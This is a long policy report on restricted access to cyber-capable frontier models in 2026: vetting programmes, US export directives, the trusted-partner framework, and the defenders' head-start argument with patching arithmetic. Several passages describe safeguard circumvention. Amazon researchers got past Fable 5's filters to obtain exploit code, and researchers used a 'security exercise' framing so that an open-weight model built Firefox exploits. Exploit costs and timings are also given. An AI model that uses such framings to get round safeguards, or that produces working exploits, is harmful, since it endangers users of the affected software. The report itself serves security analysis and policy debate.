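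From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant login and ban long-lived keys. The existing seven-day limit reduces the time a thief can use a stolen key, but a week is still long enough for a serious attack.

Approval normally covers only an organisation's work on its own systems and independent research into flaws that it reports responsibly. A security firm that wants to use Claude for clients needs a further approval. In the simplest arrangement, the firm's staff operate the model and clients receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers send their own requests to a model with reduced safeguards, because it would have vetted the seller without knowing who the users are.

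Mythos access has become cheaper as well as wider. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 10 November that prices for Mythos 5.2 start at $8 for a million tokens of input and $40 for a million tokens of output. Mythos Preview was about three times as expensive in April. For a modest job, a small firm may now find the security requirements a bigger obstacle than the bill, since it has to provide background checks and company devices before it can do offensive work.

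### What Fable's users are denied

Anthropic published one set of test results for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, with separate Mythos scores only where Fable's safeguards interfere. Most of the tests, which cover programming, office work, web research, robotics and computer control, have no separate score, and on these a member of the public gets the same performance as a vetted organisation. On a test of scientific research tasks, the safeguards make a small difference, and Fable scored 74.6 per cent to Mythos's 75.3.

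The comparison gives scores for Mythos but not Fable on three tests of cybersecurity and protein design. Mythos scored 76.3 per cent on one set of cybersecurity tasks, 89.6 per cent on rediscovering known vulnerabilities, and 85.1 per cent on designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, which is useful in making medicines. The comparison therefore shows which kinds of work the safeguards interrupt, but not how much of that work Fable would still complete.

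Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 67.6, 81.3 and 82.6 per cent on the same tests. Mythos scored higher on each, but by less than ten percentage points. Anthropic's approved cybersecurity users also get reduced safeguards on Opus, so for many jobs the reduced safeguards may matter more to them than access to a stronger model. OpenAI's completion rates also support this.

The people who lose out include many with no interest in hacking, such as those who design proteins. A chemist with an ordinary account has the same underlying model as a vetted laboratory but may not be able to use it for the task she needs. She can apply to be vetted, but until she is approved she has to use another tool.

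### Thirty days of records

A vetted user can turn out to be dishonest or lose control of an account, so developers also want to monitor use after approval. Many businesses had used Claude under a zero data retention agreement, which meant that Anthropic did not keep their requests or Claude's answers. With Fable 5, the company began keeping both for 30 days. Anthropic says the change took effect on 9 June 2026 and did not affect consumer accounts, whose data it already kept.

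An attack can be spread over many sessions and accounts, each of which looks harmless alone. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that stolen business accounts are hard to detect unless the company can watch for unusual behaviour over time. Anthropic says it does not train models on business customers' data without explicit permission.

Banks, law firms and hospitals often cannot let an outside company keep their confidential material. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for them on 1 September. Customers will be able to store the records in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems will search the records for signs of serious misuse and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff will investigate. Until the system is ready, eligible members of the Cyber Verification Program who already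 have zero data retention can keep it for Mythos 5.2.

This should work well when the customer is the victim, for example of a stolen key or an AI agent that has exceeded its instructions. It looks weaker against an organisation that is itself misusing the model, because the warning goes to the people responsible. In such cases Anthropic would depend more on its checks before granting access and on blocks during the conversation.

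OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August that also lets customers keep the data on their own infrastructure, according to The Stack. The company told Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had chosen not to share it. Some security researchers objected that autumn, fearing that OpenAI would train on their methods and then compete with them. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. Researchers who doubt that promise have a reason to choose an open-weight model.

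### Access through a third party

In the best-known failure of these controls, a small group of unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems on the day Anthropic announced it (The Next Web, *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*). Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

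Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, wrote that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. The case is therefore evidence that unauthorised people can gain access to a restricted model, but not that they caused harm in this instance. The contractor worked for Anthropic, so stricter vetting of customers would not have prevented the breach. A developer that withholds a model from the public also has to control access among its own staff and suppliers.

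## Who decides which organisations get access

In April 2026 Anthropic itself chose the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI decided who could join its own programme. By the end of June, US officials had a say in who could use the newest models from both companies.

### The order of 2 June

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles US electronic intelligence, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

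The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A participating developer could give the government a covered model for up to 30 days, then release it to "trusted partners" selected jointly with officials. Under the order, this early access was meant to promote secure innovation and better protect critical infrastructure.

The law firm Latham & Watkins noted that the 30-day period comes before the partners get the model, not before the public does. Vetted defenders could therefore wait up to a month for a finished model, which is a long time if open-weight models follow four to seven months behind. The order also did not specify how to choose the partners.

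The order's section on the framework does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), warned that companies could still come to feel obliged to accept the review period and the list of partners. The section also does not limit the government's other powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### The ban on foreign users

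On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The order was an export-control directive, which normally limits the transfer of sensitive technology abroad.

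Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the case was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The law firm warned that businesses might also have to check who was behind indirect requests, such as when a foreign employee used an office program that automatically passed questions to Claude.

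Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model that no directive could switch off, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit.

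Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but some outsiders agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the government's action. The directive gave no details of the security concern. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the administration's broader worry was that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries could misuse advanced models.

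On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, which MeriTalk describes as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed off for everyone. The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which suggests that officials cared mainly about who was using it. They could examine a short list of organisations but not Fable's millions of users.

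Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but interrupted ordinary programming work more often. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In a letter that Reuters saw, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for its current and future models. Sobhan adds that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

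Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick's public statement that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Fable 5 had first gone on sale without a permit, but it needed the government's approval to return.

### GPT-5.6 and its twenty customers

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models the day Mythos 5 came back. It had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities beforehand, and officials asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) went further, saying that only customers approved by the administration, roughly 20 in number, could use the main model, Sol. OpenAI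 did not name them. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government was approving access customer by customer.

OpenAI's own risk assessment did not require such a short list. The company rated Sol below "Critical", its top level for hacking ability, because the model had found flaws in Chrome and Firefox but had not built a complete working attack on its own. The preview also covered Luna, a small model priced at a fifth of Sol's rate.

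The company accepted the request as the quickest way to a general release, which it expected within weeks. But it said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who had co-written a bipartisan bill to regulate AI, objected to how officials were choosing the customers: "No law. No process. No oversight."

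### Was it voluntary?

In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the government had taken over decisions the companies used to make (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). One person said that future launches would need explicit government approval of the partners involved. That week the White House had launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which companies and the government would find and fix software flaws together. A source told CNBC that Gold Eagle would also give the White House control over which companies could use new models.

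A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government did not approve private companies' releases, that any testing or meetings were voluntary, and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

The official's account matches the text of the June order, which lets a developer decline to take part. It fits less well with Lutnick's statement about approving Fable 5. The order also describes the clearinghouse as coordinating the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches, with no role in choosing who may use a model. CNBC's claims about Gold Eagle and future launches rest on anonymous sources, so they are weaker evidence than OpenAI's public statement that it limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Still, a developer that had just seen a competitor lose its best models overnight had good reason to agree to such a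 request, even if it had no legal duty to.

### The trusted-partner list

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. It invited companies to a briefing the next day but did not publish the framework. An official told The Next Web that the document was unclassified, but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, and the administration said it was talking to many more companies.

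Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) described parts of the framework, based on people briefed on the White House meetings. The framework covered only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but it defined neither term clearly. Several parts of the administration would join the government's 30-day review, during which the models would be kept in high-security environments that logged every user. It remained unclear who the trusted partners were, or whether a foreign government could become one.

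Trade groups and commentators objected to the secrecy. Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that outsiders could not learn the criteria, the partners or which companies the White House had invited. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) welcomed the government's efforts on AI safety but asked Trump to publish the framework and develop it openly. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

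The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted partner programme that month as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", but reported that nobody outside the administration understood how it worked. A company that does not know the criteria cannot tell whether to apply, or what to improve after a rejection. It would also struggle to challenge the decision in court, because the June order states that it creates no legally enforceable rights.

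On 29 September six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". These commitments concern how developers supervise themselves and do not obviously change who selects a model's first users. An auditor might check whether a company follows its own vetting rules, but that would not help a hospital find out how to join the federal list. The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

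In December 2026 most defenders who want fewer restrictions apply to the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish conditions for their programmes, and Anthropic reviews applications for its highest level with the government. Official approval has not become a standing requirement for public access to powerful models, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly in September despite rating it Critical. The federal list matters earlier, before a developer releases a covered model even to its partners. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much influence officials still have over that choice.

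### Who gets left out

The June order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that need better cybersecurity tools. It directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to help them get such tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". But this help is separate from the selection of trusted partners, so a rural hospital could qualify for it without getting early access.

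Smaller organisations can still benefit when their suppliers are members, and many of the organisations Anthropic added to Glasswing in June maintain widely used code. But this helps a hospital less with problems in how it runs its own systems, such as a badly configured network or an old machine that nobody has updated.

Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that companies and governments use, and many of these volunteers live outside the United States. Denying them access to a model can leave American users of their code exposed too. The June directive would have barred a German volunteer from Mythos 5 even if American banks ran the volunteer's code. The first organisations to get the model back were all American, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other domestic and international partners when the government lifted the controls.

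Allied governments had little more certainty about access. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, yet the ban covered British citizens like all other foreigners. Some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI. When Axios asked in August whether foreign governments could become trusted partners, the EU declined to comment and the UK did not respond (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

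### What members gain over their competitors

A company with early access can fix its products before its competitors know what to look for. A security firm with early access can find flaws for its clients that an excluded firm would miss, and advertise that it did. Before the government became involved, the developers' early users often included their major business customers, according to CNBC, so companies that already spent heavily on AI had an advantage in getting access.

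Outside security work, a bank or phone maker in Glasswing had a lead of only nine weeks before the public could use a model of the same class. A company that sells security services has more to gain, because it competes on the tasks that Fable blocks. These are reasons to expect a commercial advantage, but measuring it would require figures on members' sales or contracts.

Selection can also affect competition among AI developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that secret rules help the large companies that have read them. A smaller developer can't prepare its next model for a review whose threshold it doesn't know. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry was in this position after the August briefing. Smaller companies may escape the review, because Axios' sources expected the framework to leave out many firms with less advanced systems.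 But they would have less influence over rules that might apply to them later.

### Criteria that could be defended

Anthropic chose organisations for Glasswing mainly by how many people a successful attack on their code could hurt. This favours big companies, but a small project can also rank highly if enough other software depends on it. The number of people at risk is a better measure than revenue because it includes everyone a repair would protect, even those who have never bought anything from the organisation.

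Giving an organisation access protects its users only if someone can fix the flaws it finds. According to Anthropic, Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and somebody had to check and fix them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a payment company has 20 million users and a 50 per cent chance of fixing the flaws an attacker would otherwise use. Giving it access would protect 10 million people on average. A volunteer project with 300 million users but only a 5 per cent chance of fixing its flaws would protect 15 million. If the programme also paid for an engineer who raised that chance to 25 per cent, the figure would be 75 million. Ability to fix flaws is therefore a reason to give the volunteers help along with access. If the programme used it only to rank applicants, it would push out projects that have few staff but many users.

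An applicant's own security matters because each new member gives attackers another way to reach the model. Suppose each member independently has a one in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in during the programme's first months. The chance that at least one does so is then about 5 per cent with 50 members, 18 per cent with 200 and over 99 per cent with 5,000. Strict security standards like Anthropic's reduce the risk, but they exclude small organisations that cannot afford them, some of which may have the weakest defences and the most to gain from access.

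Nationality is harder to defend as a general test. It might keep out some foreign intelligence agencies, but it also excludes defenders from allied countries and admits any criminal with an American passport. The 12 June directive made this worse by applying to individual users, whose nationality Anthropic could not quickly check. Officials could instead assess an organisation's ownership and its links to hostile governments, which they can judge better than a software company can.

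That knowledge is a good argument for giving the government some part in selection, and so is the risk that developers may favour their best customers. Anthropic objected to the June directive, but still said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. The same conditions would help organisations seeking access, which need to know the criteria and how to contest a refusal. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program meets part of this need by publishing its requirements.

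### Hundreds of thousands of defenders

Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of defenders to need the most advanced tools, and agrees with its critics that a membership list will never cover them all. Cybersecurity Dive concluded that the company could never enrol them all by hand. Anthropic's answer was to keep expanding Glasswing, accept more applications through its verification programme, and release models of the same class to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. In the meantime, it offered Claude Security, which uses its public models to scan code and suggest patches, and shared the tools it had built for Glasswing's partners with trusted security teams that asked for them.

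On 2 June Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards strong and precise enough for such a release. A week later it launched Fable 5, with filters it had deliberately set to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anyone could now use the model, but a hospital's security team still needed Anthropic's approval to search its own software for vulnerabilities without those blocks.

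## The head-start argument for restricting access

A developer that makes that hospital wait can argue that the wait protects it. In the meantime, the companies and volunteers who write the hospital's software can use the model to find flaws and fix them, so that fewer remain when attackers get something similar. The argument has four premises:

1. The model finds serious flaws faster than people can.
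2. Defenders who get it first can fix many of those flaws and get the fixes onto users' machines.
3. Attackers will get the same capability, but later.
4. The fixes that defenders make in the meantime go on protecting people afterwards.

The head-start argument doesn't require the restriction to last. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. The first such model that anyone could download came sooner, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could build complete exploits on its own. It credited Project Glasswing with giving defenders a head start, which on these dates lasted roughly four to five months.

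### Adaptation buffers

The idea is older than Glasswing. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner gave the name "adaptation buffer" to the time between the best models reaching a dangerous capability and that capability becoming widely available. During the buffer, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

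Toner argues that training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but once one model has reached a given level, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. A government that wanted to permanently restrict a particular capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, would therefore have to monitor more and more people. Toner compares this with a world in which building a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium, until the government had to scrutinize anyone with a large plot of land because of the traces in the soil.

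She concludes that permanent restriction would be ineffective and damage people's freedom. But she favours limited delay because it lengthens the buffer. Better forecasts of upcoming model capabilities also lengthen it, since people can start preparing earlier.

Trusted access is a fairly narrow use of such a buffer. Toner wants defenders to build tools with the best available models, but she also wants to train operators of critical infrastructure and plan for economic recovery from a major attack. The hospital could benefit from the training and planning without using a restricted model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued more generally for adaptation as a complement to measures that change what AI systems can do. It used "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to adapt.

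Toner acknowledges that the plan may fail. The buffer may be too short for infrastructure operators to make the necessary changes, and a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Still, people who think restriction must eventually fail can accept most of her advice. A commentary in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments focus on tightening security instead.

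### How slow patching uses up a head start

Suppose a model finds a flaw on day 0, a fix is ready at once, and the share of systems still without the fix halves every h days. During a head start of G days the share halves G/h times. The share still exposed when attackers get the capability is therefore

2^(−G/h).

The table shows this share for two patching speeds and two head starts. The head starts roughly match AISI's finding that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months on hacking tasks. The patching speeds are illustrative, not measured.

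| Time for the unpatched share to halve | Exposed after 120 days | Exposed after 210 days |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 40% | 20% |
| 270 days | 73% | 58% |

Slow patching can matter more than a few months of lag. Among the slow patchers, three more months of head start lower the exposed share from 73 to 58 per cent. Patching three times as fast, with no extra head start, lowers it to 40 per cent. To get the same result through delay alone, a developer would have to hold the capability back for 360 days.

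The formula understates the exposed share because it assumes a patch is ready on day 0. If finding and fixing the flaw takes d days, only G − d days remain for installing the patch, and the exposed share becomes 2^(−(G − d)/h). Anthropic put the average time to patch a severe flaw found by Mythos Preview at two weeks. At that pace, a flaw found on day 60 would have a patch on day 74. With a 120-day head start and a halving time of 90 days, 70 per cent of systems would still be exposed when the head start ended, compared with 40 per cent if the patch had been ready on day 0.

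Real systems also vary widely in how fast they update. Suppose 80 per cent update automatically, with a halving time of 10 days, and the other 20 per cent have a halving time of a year. About 29 per cent of all systems are still exposed after 30 days, 16 per cent after 120 and 13 per cent after 210. By day 120 nearly all the exposed systems are slow ones, and three more months would protect few of them. Their owners would need help to patch faster, or protection that doesn't depend on patching.

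### How many flaws defenders found

Anthropic says Glasswing's first partners found 10,000 or more high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month, with most partners finding hundreds each. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high- or critical-severity.

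These totals are based on what the partners told Anthropic. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders cannot measure what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own code and quietly patch. They can learn more from Anthropic's separate scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible flaws there and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of the severe ones. They confirmed 91 per cent as real but only 62 per cent as high or critical. If the same 62 per cent rate applied to the partners' total, it would still include more than 6,000 severe flaws.

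Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has published much more detail than most partners. Its work with Anthropic began before Glasswing, with an earlier model. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025.

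Mozilla then tried Mythos Preview and, in Firefox 150 alone, fixed 271 of the bugs the model found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* lists 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. The bugs that AI helped Mozilla find included one that was 15 years old and another that was 20. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in all in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

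Mythos Preview accounts for only part of that jump. Mozilla had also built a harness, software that gives a model tools and a work plan. The harness let the model test suspected bugs by running code and discard many false alarms before a person saw them. Outside researchers reported 41 of April's bugs, and Mozilla's staff found others with different models or older methods.

Mozilla rated the 180 bugs high-severity based on the kind of crash each one caused. It doesn't build an exploit before assigning this rating, but assumes that a determined attacker might be able to. One such bug is usually not enough to take over a computer, because Firefox runs each website's code in a restricted compartment, called a sandbox, and an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get out. Fixing a large number of bugs removes flaws that an attacker could have combined, even if few were dangerous alone.

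### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Some security experts thought Anthropic had oversold Mythos. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier (2026) called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch, and that Anthropic wanted people to trust its data without seeing the details.

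Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models. Aisle, a security firm that uses AI, claimed that its system outperformed Mythos in several tests. Aisle has a product to promote, so its claim warrants the same caution as Anthropic's.

The sceptics have good evidence on finding flaws. Anthropic agrees that public models can find many flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Before it had Mythos Preview, Mozilla used Opus 4.6 to find what it called an impressive number of unknown flaws. Mozilla found 22 bugs with Opus 4.6 and 271 with Mythos Preview, but the tools and the amount of searching also changed, so the figures are not a fair comparison of the two models. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* adds that an elite human researcher could have found every bug the company had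 seen.

But elite researchers are scarce, and a model that only matches their skill can examine far more code. Mozilla thinks this favours defenders in the long run. An attacker can pay for months of human work to find one flaw, while a defender has to worry about all of them. If finding flaws becomes cheap for everyone, the attacker loses much of that advantage.

Mythos Preview stood out more clearly at building exploits. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested several of Anthropic's models on the same 21 recent patches for the core of Windows. Mythos Preview built eight complete exploits from them, while Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model at the time, built none. Anthropic ran this test too, but some outsiders also saw a large improvement. AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network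 attacks, and the security company XBOW called it a "significant step up over all existing models" at exploiting websites.

If public models could already find many flaws, defenders outside Glasswing lost less by waiting than Anthropic's announcement suggested, because they could have started searching their own code with them at once, as Mozilla did. By the same reasoning, Glasswing's members gained less from the restricted model than their bug totals suggest, since a public model with a good harness would have found some of the same bugs. The sceptics' evidence weakens the case for keeping Mythos Preview from attackers much less, since attackers had the most to gain from its ability to build exploits.

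### From a report to a working fix

Schneier's complaint about patches was still fair in November. The table compares Anthropic's open-source figures for 22 May, copied by Openwall (2026), with those for 2 November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

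Over those 164 days, reports increased by about 21 a day and patches by about three. The true number of reports was somewhat higher, because Anthropic stopped counting the many it found to be duplicates of its other findings (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

In May Anthropic said the number of patches was small because most reports were still well within the usual 90-day deadline, some maintainers fixed flaws without announcing it, and many had more work than they could handle. The deadline cannot explain much of the November figure. Even if all 629 patches had been for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60 per cent of those early reports would have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of those reports may have been duplicates, and Anthropic may have missed some quiet fixes, but the shortage of maintainers' time looks like the main cause. Several maintainers had asked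 Anthropic to slow down.

Checking the reports takes some of that time. By November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without having an outside firm check them first, though some maintainers had asked to receive reports this way. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) argues that this practice shifts the work of validating reports onto volunteers. For instance, curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they did not consider them vulnerabilities.

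VulnCheck, a security company, counted 217 fixes from the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which is lower than Anthropic's own total. Both counts are a small share of what Anthropic had reported, since even its own total is only an eighth.

VulnCheck also found Anthropic credited in 442 CVE records, the standard public catalogue entries for software flaws, or about 0.5 per cent of the year's total. As far as VulnCheck could tell, attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws. This could mean that most of the flaws were unimportant, or that defenders fixed them before attackers could use them. The number of records is also a poor guide to the number of repairs, because Mozilla put 316 of the bugs it fixed in Firefox 150 into just three records, and many of Anthropic's other findings are still confidential.

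The simple model can include flaws that are never patched. If defenders fix a share p of all flaws, the average exposed share after the head start is 1 − p + p × 2^(−G/h). With a head start (G) of 120 days and a halving time (h) of 90 days, fixing every flaw would leave 40 per cent of systems exposed to the average flaw, while fixing 12 per cent of flaws would leave 93 per cent exposed. The real situation is probably better, because maintainers tend to fix the worst flaws first. In May they had patched 75 of the 530 most severe flaws, or 14 per cent, compared with 6 per cent of flaws overall.

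Companies that fix their own code are much faster, largely because they don't have to report flaws to volunteers and wait. Users of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, or about 100 a day. They were using Opus 4.7, a public model, so these repairs did not depend on restricted access. Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner, put over five times as many patches as usual into one release. The premise that defenders can fix many flaws therefore holds well for a company such as Mozilla but poorly for an overstretched volunteer project.

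Then users have to install the fixes. Firefox downloads them automatically and needs only a restart. For Windows, Xiao and colleagues cite Microsoft's Autopatch service as an example of fast patching. It typically offers an update to 90 per cent of an organisation's devices within seven days and forces a restart on day 11. Most of these machines could install several rounds of fixes during a four-month head start. Medical devices and industrial control systems may have to wait for a scheduled maintenance period or for the manufacturer to act, so four months may not be enough for even one update.

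### When a fix informs the attacker

A published fix protects everyone who installs it, but it also shows attackers where the flaw was. In Xiao and colleagues' study, Mythos Preview received 18 patches for the part of Firefox that runs websites' code, and built working exploits for eight of the flaws. The first took just under an hour. An attacker with the model could have had that exploit 18 days before Mozilla released the fix in Firefox. The median patch in the study was public for 19 days before its release.

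The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Organisations often use Microsoft's estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw to decide what to patch first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws "less likely" or "unlikely". Mythos Preview triggered 13 of these 14 and built a complete exploit for one that Microsoft had rated "unlikely". Administrators who postponed those updates because of the ratings would have taken a bigger risk than they realised.

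These exploits were not complete attacks. The Firefox test used one component by itself, without the browser's sandbox, and the Windows flaws help only an attacker who already has limited access to the machine. A criminal would also need to find victims and avoid detection. But writing the exploit used to be the slowest part. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, which found that attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 publicly known flaws.

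When that study appeared in June, attackers could not download a model as good as Mythos Preview, but by October they could download one good enough to break into Firefox. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tested GLM-5.3 against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. The model had only the information available on each release date, including fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. It broke into every version. If a user loaded a malicious web page, the attacker could read files on that user's computer.

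Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work overall, including building a realistic test environment. A criminal starting from nothing might spend more than $1,000 per attack at first, but could reuse a working set-up for later versions. The researchers described the task to the model as a security exercise, and neither Z.ai nor any other provider blocked it.

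Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed, although Epoch AI spent about $100,000 on those too. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions needed a second flaw that nobody had made public. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it, which should make later attacks of this kind harder.

Firefox and Chrome now both release updates every week. That is much faster than the 19 days that Xiao and colleagues measured, but a model that needs 12 to 48 hours can still finish before the next update. Attackers already move this fast. Digital Today reports that they exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, within 20 hours of its disclosure, and one in the software Marimo within ten. It does not report whether they used AI.

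InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an argument by the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can turn even small public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. He thinks agreements to keep a flaw secret now protect less than they did, because open-source fixes appear in public code before users get them. He wants projects to patch and release faster.

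A rough calculation shows when publishing a fix pays off. Suppose attackers have a chance q of finding a flaw if nobody publishes a fix, and are certain to learn of it if somebody does. Without a fix, the expected share of exposed systems is q. With one, the share is 2^(−t/h) after t days, which falls below q after

h × log₂(1/q) days.

If q is 20 per cent, publishing the fix becomes better than keeping quiet after 23 days for systems with a halving time of 10 days, and after 209 days for those with a halving time of 90 days. If better models raise q to 90 per cent, the wait for the slower systems falls to 14 days. The figures are invented, and the comparison covers harm on a single day rather than the total over time. But it suggests that keeping quiet about a flaw becomes less useful as capable models spread, because attackers would probably find it anyway.

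The calculation also gives a reason to publish fixes early in a head start. When maintainers released a fix in May, it revealed the flaw, but few attackers could then quickly turn that flaw into an exploit. By November, maintainers had still not patched most of the flaws Anthropic had reported. When they do, attackers will be able to study the fixes with GLM-5.3 or something better, and users of the affected software will have gained little from the months when only vetted defenders had the model.

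A company that keeps its source code private can avoid the problem by publishing the fix and the update together, although the Windows results show that a capable model can also work from the finished program. Epoch AI recommends that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship and shorten the time between test versions and the general release.

### What stays fixed

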